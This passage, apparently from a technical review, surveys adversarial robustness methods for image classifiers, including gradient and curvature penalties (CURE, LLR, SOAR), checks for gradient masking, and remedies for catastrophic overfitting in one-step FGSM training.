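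Each batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 63% of the 2.94 seconds for PGD training. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. The saving is modest because PGD training used only three attack steps.

A stronger penalty, with weights 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. At epoch 43, a model trained instead on one-step FGSM attacks from random starting points was 0.8 points less accurate under PGD than the penalty-trained model. Its robust accuracy then collapsed, and by epoch 57 it was below 10% under 100-step PGD.

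Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an 18-layer residual network. The penalty gave 39.6% AutoAttack accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 42.1% and 69.8%. A clean accuracy of 69.8% is low for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, so this baseline was probably not strong.

### Smooth activations make the difference

Earlier work had used nearly the same penalty with much less success. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. They briefly fine-tuned the ReLU, GeLU and SiLU versions, then trained each for 50 epochs with each method. The robust accuracy figures are again for AutoAttack at 4/255.

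| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD, clean | PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added one point under adversarial training and 23 points under the penalty. This fits the explanation that double backpropagation in ReLU networks leaves the jumps in slope out of the penalty's gradient. Adversarial training differentiates the loss only once, so the jumps matter less.

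The result does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLU, since the ReLU networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and of Finlay and Oberman gained real robustness. In the ResNet-50 experiment, clean accuracy also collapsed to 17%, which suggests that optimization failed at that penalty strength. A weaker penalty might well have given the ReLU network a robust accuracy above 6.8%. Even with smooth activations, performance crashed at the penalty strengths needed to rival adversarial training unless training used an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a very small initial learning rate.

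### Checking the ImageNet result for masking

The Swin model passes the checks described above. A 100-step PGD attack left it with 54% accuracy, and AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered this to 51.6%. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model left 63.6%, so the transfer attack was weaker than the direct one, as it should be. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's other attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

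The remaining gap to adversarial training therefore looks real, and further measurements suggest its source. At clean images, the penalty-trained and adversarially trained models both have an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Between a clean image and an attacked one, the gradient grows faster in the penalty-trained model. Its loss starts slightly lower than that of the adversarially trained model and ends up higher. This is expected because the penalty controls only the slope at the centre of the ball, and it explains why the gap widens with the attack budget.

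The penalty also flattens the loss at some clean images that the model misclassifies. This does not improve robust accuracy, because an image misclassified without an attack already counts as a failure. The penalty-trained model has small gradients at many more of these errors than the adversarially trained model, which has large gradients at most of the clean images it misclassifies.

Properties of the gradient other than its size also matter. In both robust models, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in the ordinary model it is largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin model to align the gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without penalizing the gradient's size. This model reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.8% on clean images. Two close variants of the method did not produce a robust model, so the finding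 depends heavily on the details of the method.

### Where ImageNet robustness stands

Adversarial training still produces the most robust ImageNet models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing models, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. The large Swin Transformer has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Also under AutoAttack, ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, reaches 60.1%, but a ResNet-101 reaches only 42.2%. Bunzel counted 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench at the 4/255 budget.

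The penalty-trained Swin model's 51.6% is not directly comparable with the large Swin model's 62.3%, because the large model has more than twice as many parameters and trained for 300 epochs. Differences of two or three points between papers mean little, because results also depend on the sample of test images. Reznik and colleagues' figures come from 1,000 images, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list the same large model at 59.6%.

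Most newer work on penalties has gone in other directions. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the largest ℓ2 gradient norm of any single output. The penalty improved a wide residual network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Both attacks follow the gradient, so these results alone can't rule out gradient masking.

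*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes models that rate image quality, for which gradient penalties are better suited than adversarial training. Perturbing an image can change its true quality, so adversarial training needs a corrected rating for every attacked image. A gradient penalty needs only the original images and ratings.

### Sensitive directions without input gradients

All the penalties so far measure sensitivity by differentiating with respect to the input, or by a finite difference along the input gradient. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, instead read sensitive directions from the activation pattern, the record of which ReLU units are on and which are off. The forward pass already computes this pattern. Their method works as follows:

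1. Let z be the vector of inputs to one layer of ReLU units, and let v be the unit vector along its negative entries. Then ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z). For z = (2, −1), v is (0, −1), and subtracting v(v·z) = (0, −1) leaves (2, 0).
2. Write every ReLU layer in this form and multiply out the whole network. One term is the network with its ReLU units removed. The other terms, which contain all the nonlinear behaviour, together respond to at most L − 1 input directions in a network with L layers.
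3. For each ReLU layer, take the difference ReLU(z) − z and pass it through the later layers without their ReLU units. This gives a vector φ of changes to the output scores.
4. Add γφ to the network's scores, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1, and penalize the loss of the result, using the network's own prediction as the label.

Minimizing this penalty discourages changes along φ that would alter the prediction. It needs some extra forward computation and one ordinary backward pass to the weights.

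Johnson and Rim tested the idea on MNIST with a small convolutional network, for which the expansion gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. With each perturbation's ℓ2 length limited to 0.1 times the image's, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of the images. Removing the seven directions from its perturbations reduced this to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%, so much of the attack's success depended on the seven directions from the expansion.

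They then trained networks with the penalty and with PGD. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Undefended | Penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

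The penalty matches three-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02 and then falls behind. Johnson and Rim regard this parity as their main result, but the undefended network does almost as well in that range. At 0.02 it trails the penalty-trained network by only about 0.3 points, or 34 of the 10,000 test images, so the test barely distinguishes a good defence from none. The larger budgets are more informative. At 0.10, the penalty provides about 80% of the improvement of three-step PGD training.

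The directions are computed from the clean image, so they describe the network less well once a perturbation has switched many units. They are also computed without the label, and the directions in which the output changes most need not point towards the nearest decision boundary. The penalty does worse under ℓ∞ attacks, which can make perturbations with a much larger ℓ2 norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it keeps 70.1% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for three-step PGD training.

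An epoch of training with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, slightly less than with three-step PGD and about a ninth of the time with 40-step PGD. At a budget of 0.075, accuracy was 94.9% under direct attacks and 97.3% under perturbations transferred from a second penalty-trained network, so the transfer check gave no sign of masking. But a long PGD attack can badly overstate robustness even on an undefended network. At a budget of 0.1, 20 runs of PGD with 1,000 steps each succeeded on only 9.8% of that network's images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0%.

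## Measuring and controlling curvature

The maximum gap between a gradient penalty and the attack it replaces depends on the curvature of the loss between the clean image and the edge of the ball. Three training methods try to reduce this gap. Under later attacks, local linearity regularization kept its reported robustness, curvature regularization lost about three points, and second-order adversarial regularization lost most of its reported robustness.

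### The second-order term

Write g for the input gradient at the clean image and H for the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. The earlier bound on the first-order error, βε²/2, assumes that the gradient changes at its fastest possible rate β throughout the ball. A closer estimate keeps the next term of the Taylor expansion:

φ(θ) ≈ L + max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of [g·δ + ½δᵀHδ]

Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. If ν is not negative, maximizing the two terms separately shows that the maximum is at most

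ε‖g‖₂ + ½νε²

The bound is exact when g points along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν. Otherwise the attacker must split the budget between slope and curvature. For example, let g = (1, 0) and ε = 0.2, and let the curvature be 0 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second. The gradient penalty is 0.2. The best perturbation is (0.1, 0.17), which raises the loss by 0.25, and the bound is 0.4.

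Standard methods solve this quadratic problem exactly for an ℓ2 ball. For an ℓ∞ ball it is NP-hard, as Ma and colleagues point out.

A loss that is convex in the input never falls below its tangent, so φ(θ) ≥ L + ε‖g‖*. The gradient penalty ε‖g‖* therefore never overestimates how much the worst-case perturbation increases the loss.

In the logistic example at ε = 0.25, the second-order term is ½ × 0.42 × 0.25² = 0.0131, which raises the estimate from 0.1865 to 0.1997. The true robust loss is 0.2014. A small gap remains because the curvature grows from 0.42 at the clean input to 0.60 at the attacked one.

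### Zero gradient, high curvature

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and moving an input by δ changes the correct class's lead over the other to 4 − 80δ². The lead peaks at δ = 0, so the input gradient there is zero, and the loss is 0.018. A gradient penalty therefore adds nothing to the loss at this input, whatever the penalty's norm or weight. At δ = 0.25, however, the lead is −1, so the model misclassifies the input and the loss is 1.31.

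The curvature of the loss at the clean input is 2.9, so adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.11, which is still far too low. The curvature is small because the model is confident. At the peak, it equals the curvature of the lead, 160 in magnitude, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, 0.018. This probability grows quickly as the input moves and the model's confidence falls, so a method that measures curvature only at the clean input can miss most of the worst-case increase in loss.

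### How ReLU networks bend

The output scores of a ReLU network are linear within each region of input space, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All the bending happens at the boundaries between regions. Johnson and Rim write out the change for a network without bias terms. Let F be the matrix that maps the input to the scores in one region. If crossing a boundary switches off a single unit, the matrix in the next region is

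F − cbᵀ

where b holds the derivatives of that unit's input with respect to the pixels, and c holds the effect of the unit's output on each score. The scores do not jump, because the unit's input is zero at the boundary. Their slopes do jump, but only for movements with a component along b. A perturbation that crosses many boundaries accumulates many such changes.

The loss still has nonzero second derivatives because cross-entropy is curved in the scores. Within a linear region, its Hessian is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the scores and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. This matrix is close to zero when the model is confident, and it does not depend on the distance to the next kink.

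Comparing gradients at two separate points detects a kink between them, which the second derivative at one point can miss. For f = 2·ReLU(x − 1.05), the second derivative at x = 1 is zero. But the slope is 0 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 1.1, so the finite difference, the change in slope per unit of distance, is 20. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues chose finite differences for this reason in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018).

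### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 CIFAR-10 test images. In an ordinary ResNet-18, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning the same network on adversarial images greatly reduced the curvature.

It also removed most of the advantage of multi-step attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it had 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. When the gradient hardly changes across the ball, a single step finds a perturbation nearly as harmful as 20 steps do.

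To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked how far an input must move before a two-class model misclassifies it. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise. If the loss is quadratic, the ℓ2 distance is at least

(‖g‖₂/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

For a fixed slope and a fixed c, this distance shrinks as ν grows. Replacing ‖g‖₂ with the component of g along the direction of highest curvature gives an upper bound, so the two bounds are equal when g points in that direction. The average cosine between g and the direction of highest curvature was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

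In the logistic example, the loss has to rise by 0.566 to reach log 2, its value at the decision boundary. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 2.37, the quadratic estimate is 1.17, and the true distance is 1. The quadratic "lower bound" exceeds the true distance, so it is not a guarantee for a real loss, though it is a much better estimate than the linear one.

### Curvature regularization (CURE)

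The natural quantity to penalize is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. It equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random normal vectors z, but a good estimate would need many directions. CURE instead uses one direction per image, the normalized sign of the gradient, because curvature tends to be high there:

L + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

Computing the penalty takes two backward passes to the input, compared with around ten for a strong attack. The weight update then differentiates through those two passes by double backpropagation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks for only 20 epochs.

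On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, CURE raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to 36.3% for ResNet-18 and 41.4% for a wide residual network. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%. On SVHN, at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. CURE was four to seven points behind in each comparison, though the CURE paper calls the results comparable.

The paper probably misstates the pixel scale for the step length h, which matters for any reimplementation. It gives h = 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each pixel by only 0.03 of a grey level. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same h moves each pixel by about 7/255, which is close to the attack budget and much better suited to the stated aim of measuring large-scale changes.

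### Local linearity regularization (LLR)

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalize the error of the first-order approximation itself. At a perturbation δ this error is

e(δ) = |L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − g·δ|

Let E be its largest value in the ball. Since the loss at x + δ is at most L + |g·δ| + e(δ),

φ(θ) ≤ L + ε‖g‖* + E

This bound needs no assumption about second derivatives. In the zero-gradient example, E is 1.30 and the bound equals the true robust loss of 1.31. But for a deep network, a search finds only a lower bound on E, so the computed value is not guaranteed to bound the robust loss.

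The training loss is L + λE + μ|g·δₑ|, where δₑ is the perturbation with the largest error found by the search. The gradient of e with respect to δ is, up to sign, the difference between the input gradients at x + δ and at x. Each search step therefore takes about as much computation as a PGD step. The gradient of e is zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start from a random point.

LLR saves time only if a few search steps are enough. On ImageNet, it needed two steps, while the adversarial training baseline used 30. Training a ResNet-152 took 7 hours with LLR and 36 with adversarial training on the same hardware. Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 steps for their main CIFAR-10 results, so LLR could save little time there.

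The CIFAR-10 table gives results for wide residual networks with softplus units, under perturbations of up to 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes the difference between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Both attacks maximize a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The first uses whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and the second tries every wrong class in turn.

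| Training | Clean | Highest wrong class | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training was slightly ahead of LLR under the weaker attack and three points behind under the stronger one. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust and 72.7% clean accuracy, against 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. Those figures come from 1,000 images and the weaker attack only, because trying all 1,000 classes would have taken days. If the CIFAR-10 pattern holds, the stronger attack would widen LLR's lead. At 16/255, every model's robust accuracy was below 8%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than that of adversarial training.

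### Second-order adversarial regularization (SOAR)

Ma and colleagues bound the whole second-order problem at once. They collect H and g in one matrix M with d + 1 rows, so that

g·δ + ½δᵀHδ = ½(δ, 1)ᵀM(δ, 1) − ½, with M = [H, g; gᵀ, 1]

The derivation then has three steps:

1. Enclose the ℓ∞ ball in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. The vector (δ, 1) then has a squared length of at most dε² + 1.
2. The quadratic form is at most dε² + 1 times the spectral norm of M, the most by which M can stretch a vector.
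3. Replace the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large, and estimate it by the average length of Mz for random normal z.

The resulting penalty is ½(dε² + 1) times the average of ‖Mz‖₂, minus ½. The first step in deriving it replaces the ℓ∞ ball with a larger ℓ2 ball, which greatly increases the worst-case loss. After SOAR training, PGD found an average loss of 20.2 in the ℓ2 ball and 7.0 in the ℓ∞ ball.

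The third step contains an error. The average of ‖Mz‖₂² is the squared Frobenius norm, but the average of ‖Mz‖₂ is smaller than the Frobenius norm. For a flat loss with value L, M has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and the average length is 0.80. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the supposed upper bound is then L − 0.10, which is below the true loss. The penalty still discourages slope and curvature, but it does not give the upper bound that Ma and colleagues state.

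A more serious problem in practice is that confident, correct predictions bring both g and H close to zero, so the penalty has almost no effect. Ma and colleagues first evaluated g and H at the clean image, which led to an extreme case of gradient masking. The trained network had an average confidence of 99.99% and kept 89.2% accuracy under PGD, but perturbations computed on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 2.9%.

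As a remedy, SOAR takes one attack step with half the budget and evaluates the penalty there. A ResNet-10 trained this way had 88.0% clean accuracy, 79.3% under transferred perturbations and 56.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 42.9% under 20-step PGD for the same architecture after PGD training. However, a SOAR epoch on a wide residual network took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for ten-step PGD training. SOAR also gave no meaningful robustness in networks with batch normalization.

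### Results under AutoAttack

The table compares the reported robust accuracies at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with later results. Croce and Hein attacked the PGD, CURE and LLR models, and Ma and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four component attacks on their own SOAR model. The SOAR entry is the lowest of the four accuracies, so the accuracy under all four attacks together cannot be higher.

| Training | Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
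|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Wide residual network | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE | Wide residual network | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| LLR | Wide residual network | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| SOAR | ResNet-10 | 56.1% | At most 18.3% |

AutoAttack reduced CURE's reported robust accuracy no more than it reduced that of PGD training, so CURE's robustness is real but modest. Among 49 deterministic models, only LLR's reported accuracy did not fall under AutoAttack. LLR's original evaluation was unusually thorough, with 200 steps and 20 restarts against every wrong class.

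SOAR's result depends on the loss that the attacker maximizes. Its accuracy was 53.4% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, but 18.3% under AutoAttack's targeted attack on score differences. PGD training on the same architecture gave 41.6% and 39.0%. A simpler penalty on the gradient alone, also evaluated after one attack step, gave 27.6% under the targeted attack. Adding the second-order term therefore made the network look much more robust under PGD but less robust under the targeted attack. SOAR's average confidence was still about 98%, compared with 70% after PGD training, which suggests that some masking remained. Ma and colleagues also suspect overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and an inaccurate expansion at large budgets. At a budget of 4/255, SOAR's accuracy under the targeted attack was 52.6%, compared with 60.1% for PGD training.

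Training details also affect these comparisons. Qin and colleagues measured 37.6% for the published CURE model and 45.4% for their own version with softplus units, both under the attack on every wrong class. They attribute their reimplementations' gains largely to the learning-rate schedule. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the results of CURE or LLR.

### Separating curvature from slope

Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its gradient and Hessian by ten without making the function any less linear. A robust model's Hessian may therefore be small only because its gradients are small. To remove this effect of scale, *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) divides the spectral norm of the Hessian H by the norm of the gradient g. The second-order term is at most Cε/2 times the gradient penalty, where C is this normalized curvature.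 In the logistic example, C is 1.76, so at ε = 0.25 the second-order term is 22% of the penalty.

Srinivas and colleagues bound C by a combination of the curvatures and slopes of the individual layers, which lets them control it without differentiating with respect to the input. They replace ReLU with a shifted softplus whose sharpness is trainable, fix the spectral norm of each convolution at one, and penalize both the softplus's sharpness and the scale of batch normalization. Training then needs only one ordinary backward pass per step. The resulting networks were more robust than ordinary ones at similar clean accuracy.

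A curvature bound that holds everywhere can turn Finlay and Oberman's condition into a proof that an image is safe. If the curvature of the correct class's lead never exceeds β, the first-order error at ℓ2 length r is at most βr²/2, so it doesn't have to be estimated from samples. With β = 100, the safe radius in the earlier example (margin 2, gradient norm 10) shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes such bounds from a network's layers and uses them both to certify inputs and as a training penalty.

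### Whether low curvature causes robustness

Low curvature alone does not make a model robust. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression had no curvature in its scores, yet it failed almost completely under FGSM. They blamed adversarial examples on excessive linearity, which is compatible with the case for reducing curvature because linearity makes the first-order estimate accurate but does not make it small. The first version of SOAR also had almost no robustness, even though its loss was almost flat at the clean images. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related work in which adversarial examples lie in flat regions where the model is confident.

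The best evidence that lower curvature causes robustness comes from CURE, because it changes curvature directly instead of observing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature drives the robustness and is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training. However, the penalty may also reduce the slope of the loss, because in a ReLU network a smaller J shrinks both the slope and the Hessian Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

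Qin and colleagues make this link precise for cross-entropy. If q is the probability of the correct class and ρ is the error of a quadratic approximation at δ, then

|g·δ| ≤ √(2(E + |ρ|)/q)

Penalizing only the linearity error E therefore also limits the slope. Without the separate slope term, LLR still reached 49.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.1% for the full method on the same network. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where LLR reached 41.3% without the term and 47.0% with it. These experiments show that training against nonlinearity produces robustness, but they cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of slope. An experiment could do so by varying the curvature while holding the slope and the margin fixed.

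Measurements of decision boundaries avoid part of the problem, because rescaling the scores does not move or bend a boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) corrected earlier formulas for boundary curvature and applied the corrected formulas to residual networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries, both between test images and near adversarial examples. The training method affected curvature more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. More vulnerable networks had more curved boundaries, but this correlation does not show whether the curvature caused the vulnerability.

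Another way to control curvature is to change the activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting. But *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* shows that curvature can also be too low. It varied the sharpness of smooth activations under three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The proposed explanation is that flatter activations limit what the network can represent, while sharper ones increase the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact range is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in two architectures.

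Curvature in the weights may also affect curvature in the input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that stochastic gradient descent limits input curvature without an explicit penalty because it tends to keep weight gradients small. The paper applies this result to attributions, which show how much each pixel contributed to an output. Attributions based on input gradients change less under attack when input curvature is low, even if the classification is no more robust.

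## Detecting and preventing the collapse of one-step training

Curvature in the loss harms training most when the attack is FGSM, because a single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear in the perturbation ball. Networks trained with FGSM often become moderately robust and then lose almost all robustness to PGD within one epoch, while their accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

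### What the collapse looks like

Cevher, Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and compared the model's best epoch with its last. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Epoch | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 82.0% | 94.3% | 42.6% | 41.6% |
| Last | 75.4% | 94.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

At the last epoch, the network classifies FGSM-perturbed images better than clean ones. The 94.3% accuracy under FGSM at the best epoch is odd, since a network with 42.6% accuracy under PGD should do only slightly better under FGSM. That figure may come from a different checkpoint.

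Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves towards the nearest decision boundary, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

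### Why one step stops working

Let s be the fraction of the FGSM step completed, from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the corner of the ball. Suppose the loss along this path is 0.5 + 0.5s. FGSM then finds the maximum loss, 1.0. Now suppose an update changes the loss to 0.3 + 4s(1 − s). The loss at the corner falls to 0.3, so the training objective improves, but the worst-case loss rises because the loss halfway along the path is now 1.3.

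FGSM training evaluates the loss only at the end of the step, so curving the loss function can lower the training loss as much as a real gain in robustness can. Once the loss curves this way, the step overshoots the maximum and the attacked images are nearly harmless. FGSM is then an inexact attack, as defined earlier, with a gap η of 1.0, which is too large for the guarantees to be useful.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The smaller step lowered accuracy more because it stopped before the loss came back down.

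Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how nonlinear the loss is near an image. Gradient alignment is the cosine between the input gradients at the image and at a random point in the ball around it. It is 1 for a linear loss, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise, so small perturbations switched on many ReLU units. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

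A randomly initialized ResNet-18 has an alignment of about 0.85, which explains why FGSM training works at first. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

### Random starts

The simplest remedy changes only where the FGSM step begins:

1. Draw each coordinate of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
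2. Take one step from there and clip the result to the ball: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).
3. Update the weights at x + δ.

Each update needs two backward passes, so training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Step size α | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
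|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" describes FGSM training with random initialization as as effective as PGD training, based on a comparison with older PGD results. When both methods use the same faster training schedule, PGD training reaches 4.6 percentage points higher robust accuracy but takes almost six times as long.

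Wong and colleagues attributed the gain from random starts to more varied perturbations, which fall throughout the ball and not only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety was not essential.

Their own explanation is that random starts shorten the perturbation. Its average ℓ2 length is at most

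√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

where d is the number of input values. For α = 1.25ε this is 89% of the full FGSM length, equivalent to moving every value by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, and random starts reached 45.6%. The full step reached 36.4%, even though all three runs stopped early to avoid the collapse.

A shorter step only raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. Plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255, and FGSM training with random starts worked up to 9/255 but ended with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, at still larger budgets.

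### Penalties on nonlinearity: GradAlign and ELLE

GradAlign adds gradient alignment to the training loss. With δ from FGSM and η drawn uniformly from the ball, the loss is

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ[1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

This loss requires double backpropagation, which makes training take about three times as long as plain FGSM training. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so a model cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the gradients.

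In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. But in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training with GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, as did training with random-start FGSM. A different schedule or penalty weight may explain the conflict, but GradAlign is not guaranteed to prevent collapse at large budgets.

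ELLE avoids second derivatives. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*. The method draws two random points a and b in the ball around the image and a random fraction t between 0 and 1. It then penalizes

λ[L(ta + (1 − t)b) − tL(a) − (1 − t)L(b)]²

The bracket is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. For a quadratic loss it equals −½t(1 − t)(a − b)ᵀH(a − b), so the penalty discourages curvature of either sign. LLR searches for the point where the loss deviates most from linearity, while ELLE samples points at random. ELLE needs three more loss evaluations and only ordinary backpropagation.

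### Adapting the number or length of steps

Another approach is to spend more attack steps only when the loss bends. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022) do this in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. Each step of a Frank–Wolfe attack moves the perturbation part of the way towards the corner that the current gradient signs select:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y))

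Tsiligkaridis and Roberts monitor distortion, the perturbation's ℓ2 length divided by ε√d. If the gradient signs never change between steps, the attack ends at a corner and the distortion is 1. If a two-step attack weights both corners equally and 36% of the signs change between the steps, those coordinates average to zero and the distortion is √0.64 = 0.8. The algorithm adds steps when distortion is low and removes them when it is high. A one-step attack always has distortion 1, so detecting sign changes takes at least two steps. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report training times close to those of one-step methods, with robustness nearer to that of PGD training. The time saved should shrink at larger ε, where gradient signs change more often across the ball.

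SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, keeps one step but adapts its length. Let g be the input gradient at the start, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at

α* = α/(1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

In the bent example above, the slope goes from 4 to −4, so α* is half the original step, where the loss peaks. The backward pass that updates the weights can also provide g′ with almost no extra computation. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, caps the result at 2ε and uses a running average of the slope ratio from earlier batches. It then draws a separate step between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

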